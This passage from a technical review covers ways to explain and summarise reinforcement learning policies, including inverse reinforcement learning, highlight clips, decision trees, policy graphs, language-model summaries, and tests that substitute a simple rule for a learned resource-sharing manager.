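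Showing the consequences of actions seems to help further. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) combined the bars with videos of what would have happened if a highway agent had taken its second-best action. Among 115 people, accuracy was 64% with both explanations, 45% with bars alone and 42% with videos alone. The videos may supply some of the knowledge about actions that a statement of goals leaves out. But when 49 other people tried all three versions, 26 ranked the combination last, and some found it confusing.

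### Inferring weights from behaviour

An outside auditor who has no reward formula to decompose may be able to infer one from the policy's behaviour, using *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method assumes that the policy's choices are good under some reward and searches for weights that would make them so. Each choice rules out the weights under which another action would have been better.

For example, a hint to a stuck student raises the chance of success today by 0.50 and lowers next week's by 0.20. If Tutor A gives the hint, then 0.50*w* must be at least 0.20(1 − *w*), so *w* is at least 0.29. Tutor A also stays silent with close students, which requires 0.10*w* to be at least 0.15(1 − *w*), so *w* is at least 0.6, the limit given in the first section.

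A new kind of state might narrow the range further. Suppose a hint to a tired student raises today's chance by 0.10 and lowers next week's by 0.40. Giving that hint makes sense only if *w* is at least 0.8, so an auditor who sees Tutor A give it can raise the lower limit to 0.8.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, give the general form of these inequalities:

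$$w\cdot\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,a')\big)\ge 0$$

Here *w* is the list of weights, and μ(*s*,*a*) lists how much of each outcome to expect after taking action *a* and then following the policy. The chosen action is *a*, and *a′* is any alternative. All weights that satisfy every inequality fit the behaviour equally well. They still fit if multiplied by ten, and setting them all to zero also fits, because every action is then equally good. An algorithm needs an extra rule to pick one set of weights. Lage and colleagues use maximum entropy, which roughly means assuming as little as possible beyond what the observed behaviour requires. A single set chosen this way can look more certain than it is, so an auditor should report the whole range where possible.

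The method also needs correct information about what actions do. Tutor C never gives a hint because its hints are confusing. If the auditor assumes that these hints work like Tutor A's, silence with stuck students requires *w* to be at most 0.29 and silence with close students requires it to be at least 0.6, so no weight fits. If the auditor knows that the hints reduce success both today and next week, every weight from 0 to 1 fits, so Tutor C's silence provides no information about its weights.

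### Do people infer goals or imitate?

People who see examples of a policy's choices could infer its goals, or they could find the most similar example and predict the same action. Lage and colleagues tested this with 147 people, who each saw a set of examples and then predicted nine other choices. One policy moved around a grid whose colours carried different rewards, and the other chose between four combinations of HIV drugs based on six biological measurements. An algorithm had selected each set of examples to suit either a learner that infers goals or one that imitates.

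In the HIV task, 78% of people described some form of imitation, and only one described reasoning about what a treatment was for. Accuracy was 45% with examples selected for imitation and 33% with examples selected for inferring goals, compared with 25% for guessing. On the grid, 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of examples made no significant difference there, but people who inferred goals predicted 66% of the choices correctly, compared with 27% for people who imitated.

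That last comparison involves only 31 people, who chose their own approach, so those who inferred goals may have been more attentive. Still, the difference between the tasks makes sense, because it is easy to plan a route to a blue square, but few people know how a drug will affect six biological measurements. A goal summary for a medical adviser may therefore help a doctor predict its advice more than it helps a patient. The experiment didn't test this directly, because participants had to infer the goals instead of reading them.

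### Separating preference from ability

If two policies make different choices, they may have different goals, or one may just be less capable. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a way to separate these cases and tested it on simulated cars merging into an occupied lane. They attribute a disagreement to preference only if it meets three conditions:

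1. Both policies strongly favour their own action in that state.
2. Both assign the state a similar value.
3. After each policy follows its own course for up to ten steps, both assign similar values to the states they reach.

They compared a cautious policy, whose reward gave no weight to making progress along the road, with policies that gave it increasing weight:

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious policy | Attributed to preference |
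|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The policy with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, like the cautious policy. The policies with higher weights sped up and merged in front. The method also attributed no disagreements to preference when two well-trained policies had the same weights or when one policy was undertrained, although each of these pairs disagreed at least 1,800 times.

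Tutors A and C illustrate the second condition. They disagree about stuck students, but A's best Q-value for such a student is 0.66 and C's is 0.23, which suggests that they differ in ability. Gajcin and colleagues allowed a gap of 0.1, but they rescaled the Q-values first. Without rescaling, the same cut-off would also reject A and B's disagreement over stuck students, where their best Q-values are 0.66 and 0.47, even though those two tutors differ only in their weights.

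### Policies with several objectives

Some designers train a set of policies with different trade-offs between objectives and let someone choose among them, instead of fixing the weights in advance. The useful candidates form the *Pareto front*, which contains each policy for which no other policy in the set does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A table of expected results, such as speed and energy saved, summarises what each policy achieves.

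The front can still contain too many policies to compare. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, reduce it to a small portfolio that contains a nearly optimal policy for each of a range of ways to combine the objectives, from a simple average to the worst result alone. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group policies by both their results and their behaviour in important states. They argue that results alone are inadequate, because two water-management policies could have similar expected results but very different risks of disaster.

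*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika et al., 2026) measured how often policies with similar results also behave alike. In one test, a submarine could search for treasure on either side of its starting point, and policies with almost the same results went in opposite directions. On two scales where 1 means that policies with neighbouring results also have neighbouring behaviour, the submarine policies scored only 0.57 and 0.50. Policies for two simulated robots scored above 0.94, but some with similar results still behaved differently. One made a hopping robot lunge forward with large movements, while another kept it more upright and moved it smoothly.

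Another approach connects the trade-off to particular patterns of behaviour. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, divide a policy's behaviour into short segments, group similar ones, and train new policies with one group left out. They tried this on a running robot, with speed and energy saving weighted equally. Leaving out a group of short, slow hops raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%. Leaving out one group of long, fast strides lowered the speed score by 29% and raised the energy-saving score by 11%.

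These results don't show that long strides always make the robot faster, because leaving out another group of them raised speed by 24%. The new policies also only approximate the original. Even the one trained on all the segments scored about 10% lower on speed.

### Stated goals in new situations

The policy may have learned something that merely coincided with what the designers rewarded in training. Suppose a version of Tutor A is given the length of the student's answer instead of whether the student is stuck. In the training data, stuck students always wrote short answers and students close to the answer wrote long ones, so the program learned to give hints after short answers. Every choice it made in training is consistent with a weight of 0.9 on today's problem.

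Then a new class arrives in which many students who are close to solving the problem write short answers. Under the stated goal, the tutor should stay silent, but it gives them hints. Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. Reward decomposition might not reveal it, because the components come from the same training. They would predict that a hint raises these students' chance of solving today's problem from 20% to 70%, when it actually lowers it from 90% to 80%. An overseer who checked only the students who got hints would see 80% succeed instead of the predicted 70%, and might conclude that the tutor was doing better than expected. The overseer could see the mistake only if some of these students got no hint.

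The experiments in this section support parts of the objection. The submarine policies show that stated objectives can leave out differences in behaviour that may matter, the Pacman agents show that reward values can be a poor guide to an agent's priorities, and the HRA agent shows that components can misrepresent a policy's future. But none of the experiments measured how often a policy's apparent goals fail in unfamiliar situations.

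An auditor can check whether a policy follows its stated goal or a likely substitute by constructing cases in which the two recommend different actions. For the tutor, these would be students who are stuck but write long answers, and students who are close to a solution but write short ones. If the tutor's choices depend on the length of the answer, "gives hints after short answers" is the more accurate summary, even though the designers intended something else. Until someone has run such a test, "trained to put nine-tenths of the weight on today's problem" is safer wording than "puts nine-tenths of the weight on today's problem".

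## Putting the situation back: examples, rules and written summaries

If a policy's action shares and goals are too coarse a description, and one or two added conditions don't repair it, there are four common ways to put more of the situation back:

| Summary | What it keeps of the state | Usual length | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | Everything, but only in a few situations | About five short videos | Rare moments look typical |
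| Decision tree | The conditions that best predict the action | From three tests to several thousand | It gets some cases wrong, or gets them right using different inputs from the policy |
| Policy graph | Groups of similar states and the moves between them | Grows with the number of steps in the task | Its forecasts get worse further ahead |
| Written summary | Whatever patterns the writer noticed | About a page | It can describe patterns that don't exist |

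### Clips of important moments

HIGHLIGHTS, the method that chose the "important states" for the highway and Pacman study in the previous section, picks clips by how much is at stake. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This is a close relative of criticality, which subtracts the average Q-value instead of the lowest. Here is the score for three moments in a game of Pacman, with invented Q-values for the four possible moves:

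| Situation | Share of steps | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open junction, nothing nearby | 90% | 100, 99, 97, 95 | 5 | 1 |
| Next to a power pill | 8% | 150, 110, 105, 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Ghost one step away, on one side | 2% | 100, 99, 98, 0 | 100 | 1 |

The algorithm then builds the summary while the policy plays. The numbers are the ones that Amir and Amir used:

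1. Run 50 simulated games and compute the score at every step.
2. Keep a list of the five highest-scoring moments so far. A new moment that beats the lowest one on the list replaces it.
3. Save the surrounding play as a clip of 40 steps, ten of which come after the chosen moment.
4. After adding a clip, let 50 steps pass before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

If each game lasts 1,000 steps, the Pacman in the table spends about 1,000 steps next to a ghost over the 50 games, more than enough to fill the list. All five clips would show a ghost, although a ghost is that close only 2% of the time. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the same tendency in a real Pacman agent, whose high-scoring states were beside the food or close to a ghost.

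A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, adds some variety by comparing each new moment with the most similar one already on the list and replacing that one only if the new moment scores higher. A power-pill clip can then stay on the list even though every ghost clip has a higher score. But the clips still aren't a representative sample. For the fitness adviser from an earlier section, they would have the opposite fault to the average policy. Most would show the rare users with chest pain, and a new user might expect the adviser to send nearly everyone to a doctor. An easy remedy is to print next to each clip how often its situation occurs. Amir and Amir also recommend telling viewers how likely the states are.

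The score also depends on the worst action, which may be one no sensible policy would take. In the ghost example, three of the four moves are about equally good, so the choice is easy to get right. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which presents a method for comparing two policies, uses the gap between the best and second-best actions in its HIGHLIGHTS baseline, which ranks the power pill first. Both versions rely on the policy's own Q-values. If a badly trained policy's Q-values don't reflect a danger, the dangerous state won't score highly, and the clips may leave out what an overseer needs to see.

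Even so, the clips help people judge policies. Amir and Amir showed 40 people clips of two Pacman agents at a time and asked which agent should play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better one were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, which put people off. In a second experiment with 48 people, the variety rule helped them tell apart the two agents with the most similar scores. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested 133 people and found that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were also better than random clips at showing which objects mattered to an agent's strategy. Overlays marking the parts of the screen that influenced each decision made no significant difference.

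These tasks depend on noticing what an agent can do and what it pursues. Unrepresentative clips should mislead people most when they estimate how often an agent does something, but neither study asked for such estimates. In the second experiment by Amir and Amir, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more certain, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they chose.

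A 40-step clip shows the order of events, but showing a slower change of strategy requires clips from different stages. The selection method in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) can treat distance in time as variety, which makes it more likely to include both early and late behaviour. For the planner that recommended links between players, a simpler option would be to choose clips separately from the first four and last four rounds and label them. Many advisory systems have nothing to film, so a "clip" would be a short case record, such as "second failed attempt, high maths anxiety, program gave a hint".

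### Decision trees

Unlike a handful of clips, a decision tree predicts the policy's action in every state. To fit one, researchers run the policy and record each state with the action chosen. *ReShap* describes doing this for 1,000 episodes per game. A program then finds the yes-or-no test that best separates the actions, splits the cases by that test, and repeats the search within each group. This resembles the earlier procedure for choosing conditions, except that each branch can continue with a different test. Tutor A's tree needs only one test, whether the student is stuck.

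The usual measure of fidelity is the share of *N* fresh states in which the tree *T* picks the policy's action:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[T(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\big]$$

Trees vary widely in how many tests they contain. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) uses trees with 3 to 31 tests. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports about 1,800 tests for each agent when the tree is 15 levels deep, and about 4,200 at 20 levels. A computer can check a tree of that size, but it is too long to be a practical way for a person to learn what to expect from the policy.

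How easy a tree is to read depends on its attributes as well as its length. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) points out that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to follow than a smaller one. The trees in *ReShap* are hard to read even when they are short, because their inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the game screen. A reader learns almost nothing from a test of whether the twelfth number exceeds some threshold.

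A high fidelity score can be misleading on its own, as a power-grid controller shows. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree with 100 leaves (endpoints) to a policy that relieves overloaded lines by switching connections at substations. The policy had 219 actions to choose from. The tree picked the policy's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, and one of its top three in 99.9%.

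However, a single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always predicts the same switch at substation 8. A rule that always makes that switch would therefore agree with the tree at least 89.6% of the time. If the test states have a similar mix, the rule would match the policy in at least 68% of them, and the other 99 leaves would add at most about ten percentage points. Those leaves may well cover the cases that matter most, but anyone who reports a tree's fidelity should also report how often the best single action matches the policy.

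The tree also relies on different inputs from the policy. Dmitruka and Freivalds estimated that the policy relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which parts of the grid were connected. Engineers may find rules about connections easier to check. But if the same connections occur with unusual loads, the policy may respond to the loads and the tree won't. The data came only from states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, so the tree describes how the policy behaves when the grid is under stress, not in ordinary operation.

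If a policy is partly random, each leaf can list action shares instead of one action, which makes the tree a conditional summary with different conditions on each branch. To represent a strategy that changes over time, the fitting data must include the round number or whatever else drives the change, such as a count of earlier hints. A tree for the link-recommending planner might first test the type of pair and then, for mixed pairs only, whether the game is past round seven. Without the round number or good substitutes for it, the tree would average the early and late advice, as the action shares do.

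### Graphs of where the policy goes next

A decision tree shows which action the policy takes in each state, but not what is likely to happen next. Topin and Veloso (2019) show both with Abstracted Policy Graphs in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Each node is a group of states in which the policy takes the same action, and each arrow shows the probability of moving from one group to another.

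Their method starts with a log of moves, keeping only those that the finished policy would make, and sorts the states by action. It then divides any group whose members have very different prospects. For each yes-or-no feature, it compares the average expected reward of the states that have the feature, *q*₁, with that of the states that don't, *q*₀. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the proportions of the two kinds, the feature's importance is

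$$I_f = |q_1 - q_0|\sqrt{p_1 p_0}$$

Suppose a tutor gives hints to a group in which half the students have failed once and half have failed twice, with expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. The importance of the second failure is (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.1. If this is the highest importance and it exceeds a chosen threshold, the method splits the group on that feature. It keeps splitting until no feature's importance exceeds the threshold. Counting the logged moves between groups gives the probabilities on the arrows.

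Expected reward is a convenient proxy for similar behaviour because most trained policies come with an estimate of it. It is imperfect, since two states can have the same expected reward and still lead to different actions later.

Topin and Veloso tried the method on simulated manufacturing tasks in which making one item uses up others. Each extra item doubles the number of states, and the largest task had more than a billion. The number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items, apparently because it depended mostly on how many steps the task took. The graphs consistently predicted the policy's later actions when the outcomes of actions were certain, but when outcomes were partly random, accuracy fell steadily with each further step ahead.

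Part of the reason is the assumption that the next group depends only on the current one. The quiz program always asks four questions and then stops, but if the question number isn't among the features, all four questions fall into one group. Three out of four visits to that group lead to another question and the fourth leads to the end, so the graph gives a 25% chance of stopping after each question. It would predict exactly four questions in only 11% of sessions (0.75³ × 0.25) instead of 100%. With the question number included, the graph can become a chain of four questions and a stop, and the forecast is exact.

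Graphs are therefore a natural way to show a strategy that changes because the situation does. For the link-recommending planner, an arrow might lead from sparse networks, where the planner connects defectors to cooperators, to dense ones, where it separates them. Readers could see how the strategy changes, and what changes with it, without being told the round number.

### Summaries for teams of agents

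Graphs get unwieldy when several policies work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises teams in which each agent has its own policy and observes only its surroundings. The summary of one run is a diagram of tasks, each labelled with the agents that completed it. The algorithm draws an arrow from each of an agent's tasks to that agent's next one. A task shared by several agents appears only once. Finally, the algorithm removes any arrow that a chain of other arrows already implies.

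Suppose one robot puts out a fire and another clears a path, and then they rescue a victim together. An arrow leads from each of the first two tasks to the rescue, but no arrow connects those two tasks, because either could come first.

For nine agents with seven tasks, a diagram had eight points and about eight arrows on average. Side-by-side policy graphs, one per agent, together had 534 points and 525 arrows. This comparison favours the diagrams, because each one covers a single run while the graphs cover 100. All 100 runs in this setting produced different diagrams, so no single diagram could summarise the team's usual behaviour.

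Boggess and colleagues compared policy graphs with summaries showing the three most frequent plans from 100 runs and their likelihoods. For each format, 20 participants answered six questions, such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always had to precede another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the summaries and 3.1 with the graphs, a statistically significant difference. Participants also gave seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, but the summaries scored significantly higher only on completeness.

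The new format also included a table of who did what and a written list of ordering rules. These may have helped participants more than the diagrams did. A diagram shows the order of tasks within a run, but readers have to compare diagrams from different periods to see whether the team's strategy has changed.

### Summaries written by a language model

All the formats so far leave some interpretation to the reader, who has to work out what the clips have in common or what a branch of the tree means. SySLLM, the method mentioned in the first section, gives that job to a language model. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, describe the procedure:

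1. Run the policy and use a program to turn each observation and action into text, for example "the agent is facing a locked door" and "move forward". The log also records the episode and the reward so far.
2. Give the log to a language model with a description of the task and instructions for the summary.
3. If the log is too long, have the model summarise it in parts and then summarise the summaries.
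4. Generate several candidates and use a second model to measure how similar their meanings are. Choose one at a middling distance from the average of the group, because the closest candidates tend to be general and the furthest tend to dwell on details.

The longer 2025 version of *From Actions to Words* instructs the model to report recurring patterns, responses to different situations, differences between episodes, figures such as step counts and success rates, and the agent's field of vision. It also tells the model to avoid trivial statements and write for people without technical knowledge.

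Most of the policies controlled agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. Two of the summaries captured patterns that action shares couldn't convey. One described an agent that follows the right-hand wall until it meets an obstacle. The other described a random agent that repeatedly opens and closes doors and drops keys without using them.

To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries. They split both sets into single claims and gave half credit for partial matches. On average, SySLLM covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 84% of SySLLM's. Coverage varied widely between experts, from 50% to 92% for one agent. The scores also measure agreement with people who watched a short video, rather than with the policy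 itself.

All the experts rejected the claim that one agent frequently checks for walls around it. The example summary printed in full in the 2025 version has further errors. It refers to 70 episodes, but the log contained 50. The wrong number probably came from the maximum episode length, which was 70 steps.

A more serious error is the summary's claim that the agent has a limited range of perception and must move closer to distant objects to detect them. This agent had the wide view, and the researchers had trained a separate short-sighted agent for comparison. They had instructed the model to work out the field of vision, which may have led it to give an answer that the log didn't support. The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

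### Preference and understanding

Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people to compare SySLLM's written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and analysed the answers of 192 after exclusions. Participants watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated a written summary and a set of clips. They rated the summary higher on all eight measures, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% preferred it overall.

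The second task measured understanding more directly. Each person saw either a written summary or clips and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. However, people who had read the summary were significantly more confident for the short-sighted agent.

Readers therefore clearly preferred text, but this doesn't show that they understood the policies better. The matching task arguably favoured clips, since it's easier to compare a video with another video than with a paragraph, and text did about as well anyway. But one of the three agents acted at random, which should have made that agent fairly easy to recognise. Participants also didn't have to predict what an agent would do in a new situation, as users of an advisory system would. The team summaries had nearly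 the opposite result, with better answers but few better ratings, so asking people which summary they like is a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

A written summary could describe a changing strategy in a sentence, such as "recommends more links to defectors early in the game than later". The log would need to number each round, and the summariser would need instructions to compare early and late behaviour. Summarising a long log in parts could lose a gradual trend, because each part may look steady. A program should also count the relevant choices for every claim about frequency or timing. A tutor that "usually gives a hint after two failures" might do so in 90% of such cases or in 55%, and printing the figure next to the claim would add little reading.

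## Testing a summary by letting it make the decisions

People can understand and like a summary that misses what makes the policy work. A harder test is to turn the summary into a simple policy, run it in place of the learned one, and compare the two. McKee and colleagues ran this kind of test with their encouragement planner.

The summary first has to be made into a complete rule, with an action or a set of probabilities for every state. "Gives hints to 80% of stuck students and 20% of those who are close" is complete, but "Usually gives hints to students who have failed twice" gives no figure for "usually" and leaves out the other students. Someone has to fill these gaps, so the test covers their additions as well as the original summary.

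### Comparing choices and comparing results

Comparing the rule's choices with the policy's measures fidelity, as for the decision trees in the previous section. To compare their results, researchers let the rule make the decisions for whole sessions and measure the reward. A rule can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

For example, when stuck and close students are equally common, the rule "always give a hint" matches only half of Tutor A's choices but earns 95% as much reward.

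In *ReShap*, a decision tree matched a policy's choices more closely than its score. The tree agreed with the policy, which landed a simulated spacecraft, in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the policy's score. A logistic regression, which computes action probabilities from weighted sums of the inputs, agreed less often, in 73.0% of states, but earned 198.4% of the policy's score.

Such gaps arise partly because some choices matter much more than others. A mistake can also affect later choices, since a badly timed thrust can put the lander in a position that the learned policy never reached and the rule has no data for. Even a rule that is right 99% of the time will make at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step runs. When the original policy is poor, as this one was, departing from it can be an improvement.

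### What a successful test shows

If the rule gets the same results as the learned policy, the pattern it describes is enough to produce those results under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the learned policy uses that pattern internally, even if all their choices match.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same expert policy for a simulated taxi. The networks differed only in their random starting points. The researchers then computed every state that each policy could reach while completing five jobs, and found that 82 of the policies behaved identically. But these 82 policies differed in how sensitive they were to their inputs. The fuel level, for instance, ranked second in importance for some and third for others.

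The researchers then gave more jobs to five of the policies that had behaved identically on five jobs. With seven jobs, the policies' chances of finishing were 0%, 0%, 18%, 94% and 100%. A rule that matched one of these policies perfectly on five jobs would have matched all of them, so the test couldn't have shown which ones would fail on the longer task.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of deep-learning models matched the originals less well on unfamiliar kinds of data than on familiar ones. Sometimes the simplified version failed where the original succeeded, and sometimes it outperformed the original. A substitution test should therefore include the unusual conditions in which people will rely on the summary.

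### A learned manager and a one-line rule

Koster and colleagues ran a substitution test with human players and the resource-sharing planner mentioned earlier, which they called a "manager". Four players depend on a common pool that starts at 200 units. Each round, the manager offers each player a share of the pool, and the players decide how much to keep and how much to return. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can't exceed 200 units. If everyone keeps about 29% of their share, the rest grows back to the original amount and the pool lasts indefinitely. Each player can earn more by keeping more, but if everyone does, the pool shrinks. The games lasted 40 rounds, though the players didn't know this.

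The researchers first tried managers that follow a fixed formula:

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

Here *e* is the offer to player *i* in round *t*, *R* is the size of the pool, and *c* is what a player returned in the previous round. Everyone gets an equal share when *w* = 1, while shares are proportional to what each player returned when *w* = 0.

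In Experiment 1, 40 groups played under each manager. With equal shares, the pool lasted to the end in 5% of games. With proportional shares, it lasted in 60%, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round and so had nothing to return. With an even mixture (*w* = 0.5), the pool lasted in 30% of games.

The learned manager was a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds. Koster and colleagues trained it to maximise the total amount that players kept (the surplus), using simulated players that were neural networks imitating people. With human groups, it produced a larger surplus than any of the fixed managers. The pool lasted in 65% of games, and in more than half of those, all four players were still active.

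The policy's choices followed two main patterns. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was full. It also did this in simulations when the researchers falsely told it the pool was full, so it was responding to that input. It also cut off players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

To turn this description into a rule, Koster and colleagues kept the formula and let *w* depend on the pool:

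$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The table shows the offers if three players returned equal amounts in the previous round and the fourth returned nothing:

| Pool | *w* | Offer to each of the three | Offer to the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 58.5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.0000002 | 33.3 | 0 |

This rule can produce short exclusions even though its memory covers only the previous round. Players return whole units, so someone who gets an offer below 1 has to keep it. Suppose the pool has fallen to 150 and the three contributors return 80% of their offers. The fourth player's offer is 0.07 in the first round and 0.9 in the second, when the pool has grown to 168. In the third round the pool reaches 187 and the offer rises to about 11, so the player can take part again. The changing pool determines how long the exclusion lasts, as memory might have done in the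 learned manager. Koster and colleagues also trained a manager without memory, which was only slightly less effective than the original.

### How well the rule performed

In Experiment 2, 40 groups played under each of the learned manager, the simple rule and proportional shares. In Experiment 3, 80 groups played under the simple rule and 80 under a manager retrained with simulated players that had learned from a larger set of human games. The percentages below, roughly converted from the published test statistics, estimate how often a random game under one manager would beat a random game under the other, so 50% means no difference.

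| | Surplus | Equality of players' earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | No significant difference | Simple rule ahead in 74% of pairs |
| Experiment 3 | Retrained manager ahead in 61% of pairs | Simple rule ahead in 76% of pairs |

The simple rule also produced a larger surplus than proportional shares in Experiment 2. The two formulas differ only in that proportional shares keep *w* at zero however full the pool is, so this result is strong evidence that the simple rule's response to the pool matters.

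Experiment 2 found no significant difference in surplus between the rule and the learned manager, but it was too small to show that their surpluses are equal. If the learned manager had really been ahead in 61% of pairs, as the retrained one later was, an experiment with 40 groups per manager would have found a significant difference only about 40% of the time. The equality results also show that a substitute can come close on the measure that training maximised and still differ clearly on another that people care about.

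The evidence that the two managers make the same choices is less complete. The inequality of their offers changed with the pool in nearly the same way, and most exclusions were short under both. But the relation between offers and what players returned in nearby rounds differed slightly. These comparisons come from separate games, so they don't measure how much the two managers' offers would differ in the same situation.

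The choice of exponent is another reason to be careful about treating the rule as a description of the learned manager. Koster and colleagues tried many exponents and chose 22 because it gave the largest surplus with simulated players. They did not fit it to the learned manager's offers. This is a sensible way to design a good manager, but a different exponent might describe the learned one better.

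### Why players may have preferred the rule

After Experiments 2 and 3, players rated their manager on eight statements. They judged the simple rule fairer than the learned manager, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions, and were more willing to play with it again.

However, the two groups had read different kinds of instructions. Players under the simple rule read that the manager would give to everyone when the pool was large and favour those who had returned the most when it was small. Players under the learned manager, a neural network, read only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible, a description the researchers deliberately made less informative. The difference in descriptions alone could therefore explain why people rated the rule as easier to understand, and it may also have affected how they played.

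The higher fairness ratings could also be due to earnings, which were more equal under the simple rule. Researchers could separate the effect of earnings from that of the description by testing both managers with both kinds of description. They wouldn't need to write a new description, because "shares more equally when the pool is large" is also roughly true of the learned manager.

### Rules for a network of pools

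*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) applied a similar approach to a larger game with only simulated players. Each of the 50 players has a pool shared with the players linked to them. In every round, players either contribute to all the pools they belong to or contribute nothing, and they tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. A player whose resources fall below their number of links plus one can't contribute.

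A learned planner decides how to divide each pool. The researchers approximated its decisions as a blend of three simple divisions: equal shares, shares proportional to contributions, and giving everything to the player at the centre of the pool. They then made two rules for setting the blend. The first uses the average resources of the pool's members, and the second also uses the centre player's number of links.

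The first rule's shares differed from the planner's by an average of 0.7 percentage points on networks where everyone has the same number of links. In the poorest groups, the average difference was 7 points. Those are the groups where a wrong division is most likely to leave someone unable to contribute, so the overall average understates the errors that may matter most.

The policy's blend for the poorest groups is 40% equal shares, while for all richer groups it is at least 86% proportional. The result for the poorest groups also differs from the four-player game of Koster and colleagues, where the policy made shares almost purely proportional when the pool was nearly empty. "More equal when resources are plentiful" is therefore not a general principle for sharing resources, even though it worked well in that game.

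Oin and colleagues ran both rules on new networks for 20,000 rounds, a hundred times as long as the training episodes. The resource-only rule worked well when everyone had the same number of links, but deteriorated when the numbers varied. The rule that also uses links kept cooperation high on all four types of network. This suggests that the number of links is an important condition, but the two rules were also fitted to different data. The researchers fitted the resource-only rule to the planner's decisions on even networks and the other rule to its decisions on an uneven one. Refitting the resource-only rule to the uneven network would show how much of its failure comes from leaving out the number of links.

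The study also doesn't independently confirm the rule of Koster and colleagues, because a version of that rule was one of three teachers that the planner imitated early in training. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when the planner imitated all three, but none did without that teacher. The simulated players also follow a fixed formula for copying each other, so people might respond differently to the same divisions.

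### Explaining the policy or replacing it

On two of the uneven types of network, the learned planner started well but cooperation later declined. The rule that uses links, which was derived from the planner, did better on these networks. That makes it an attractive replacement for the planner but a poor predictor of how well the planner would do there.

Testing a summary as an explanation therefore requires different evidence from testing it as a replacement. An explanation has to predict the learned policy's choices, including its mistakes, while a replacement has to produce good results, even if it doesn't resemble the original. The logistic regression for the moon lander could be a better replacement than the decision tree and still be a worse explanation.

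Replacing the policy with the simple rule makes the system much more transparent, because a description of the rule is then an exact description of how the system decides. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the flexibility of learned policies often makes them harder to interpret, and argue that researchers should identify the problems that warrant complex models. A substitution test helps identify those problems. If a one-line rule performs as well as the neural network, the network was most useful for helping people find the rule.

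Keeping the learned policy makes more sense when it achieves something important that the rule doesn't. The retrained manager in Experiment 3 produced a larger surplus, while the simple rule spread earnings more equally. The choice between them depends on how much surplus people would give up for equality, which can't be determined from the experiment. If the designers keep the learned policy, they should present the rule as an approximation and report how often and in which situations the two differ.

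### A protocol for substitution tests

1. **Fix the rule.** Write down every condition and number in it, and record whether the numbers come from copying the policy's choices or from searching for good results. Use different data for this step and for the final test.
2. **Set an equivalence margin.** Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing this limit on unimportant differences in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. Each important measure needs its own margin, so that a match on surplus can't hide a difference in equality.
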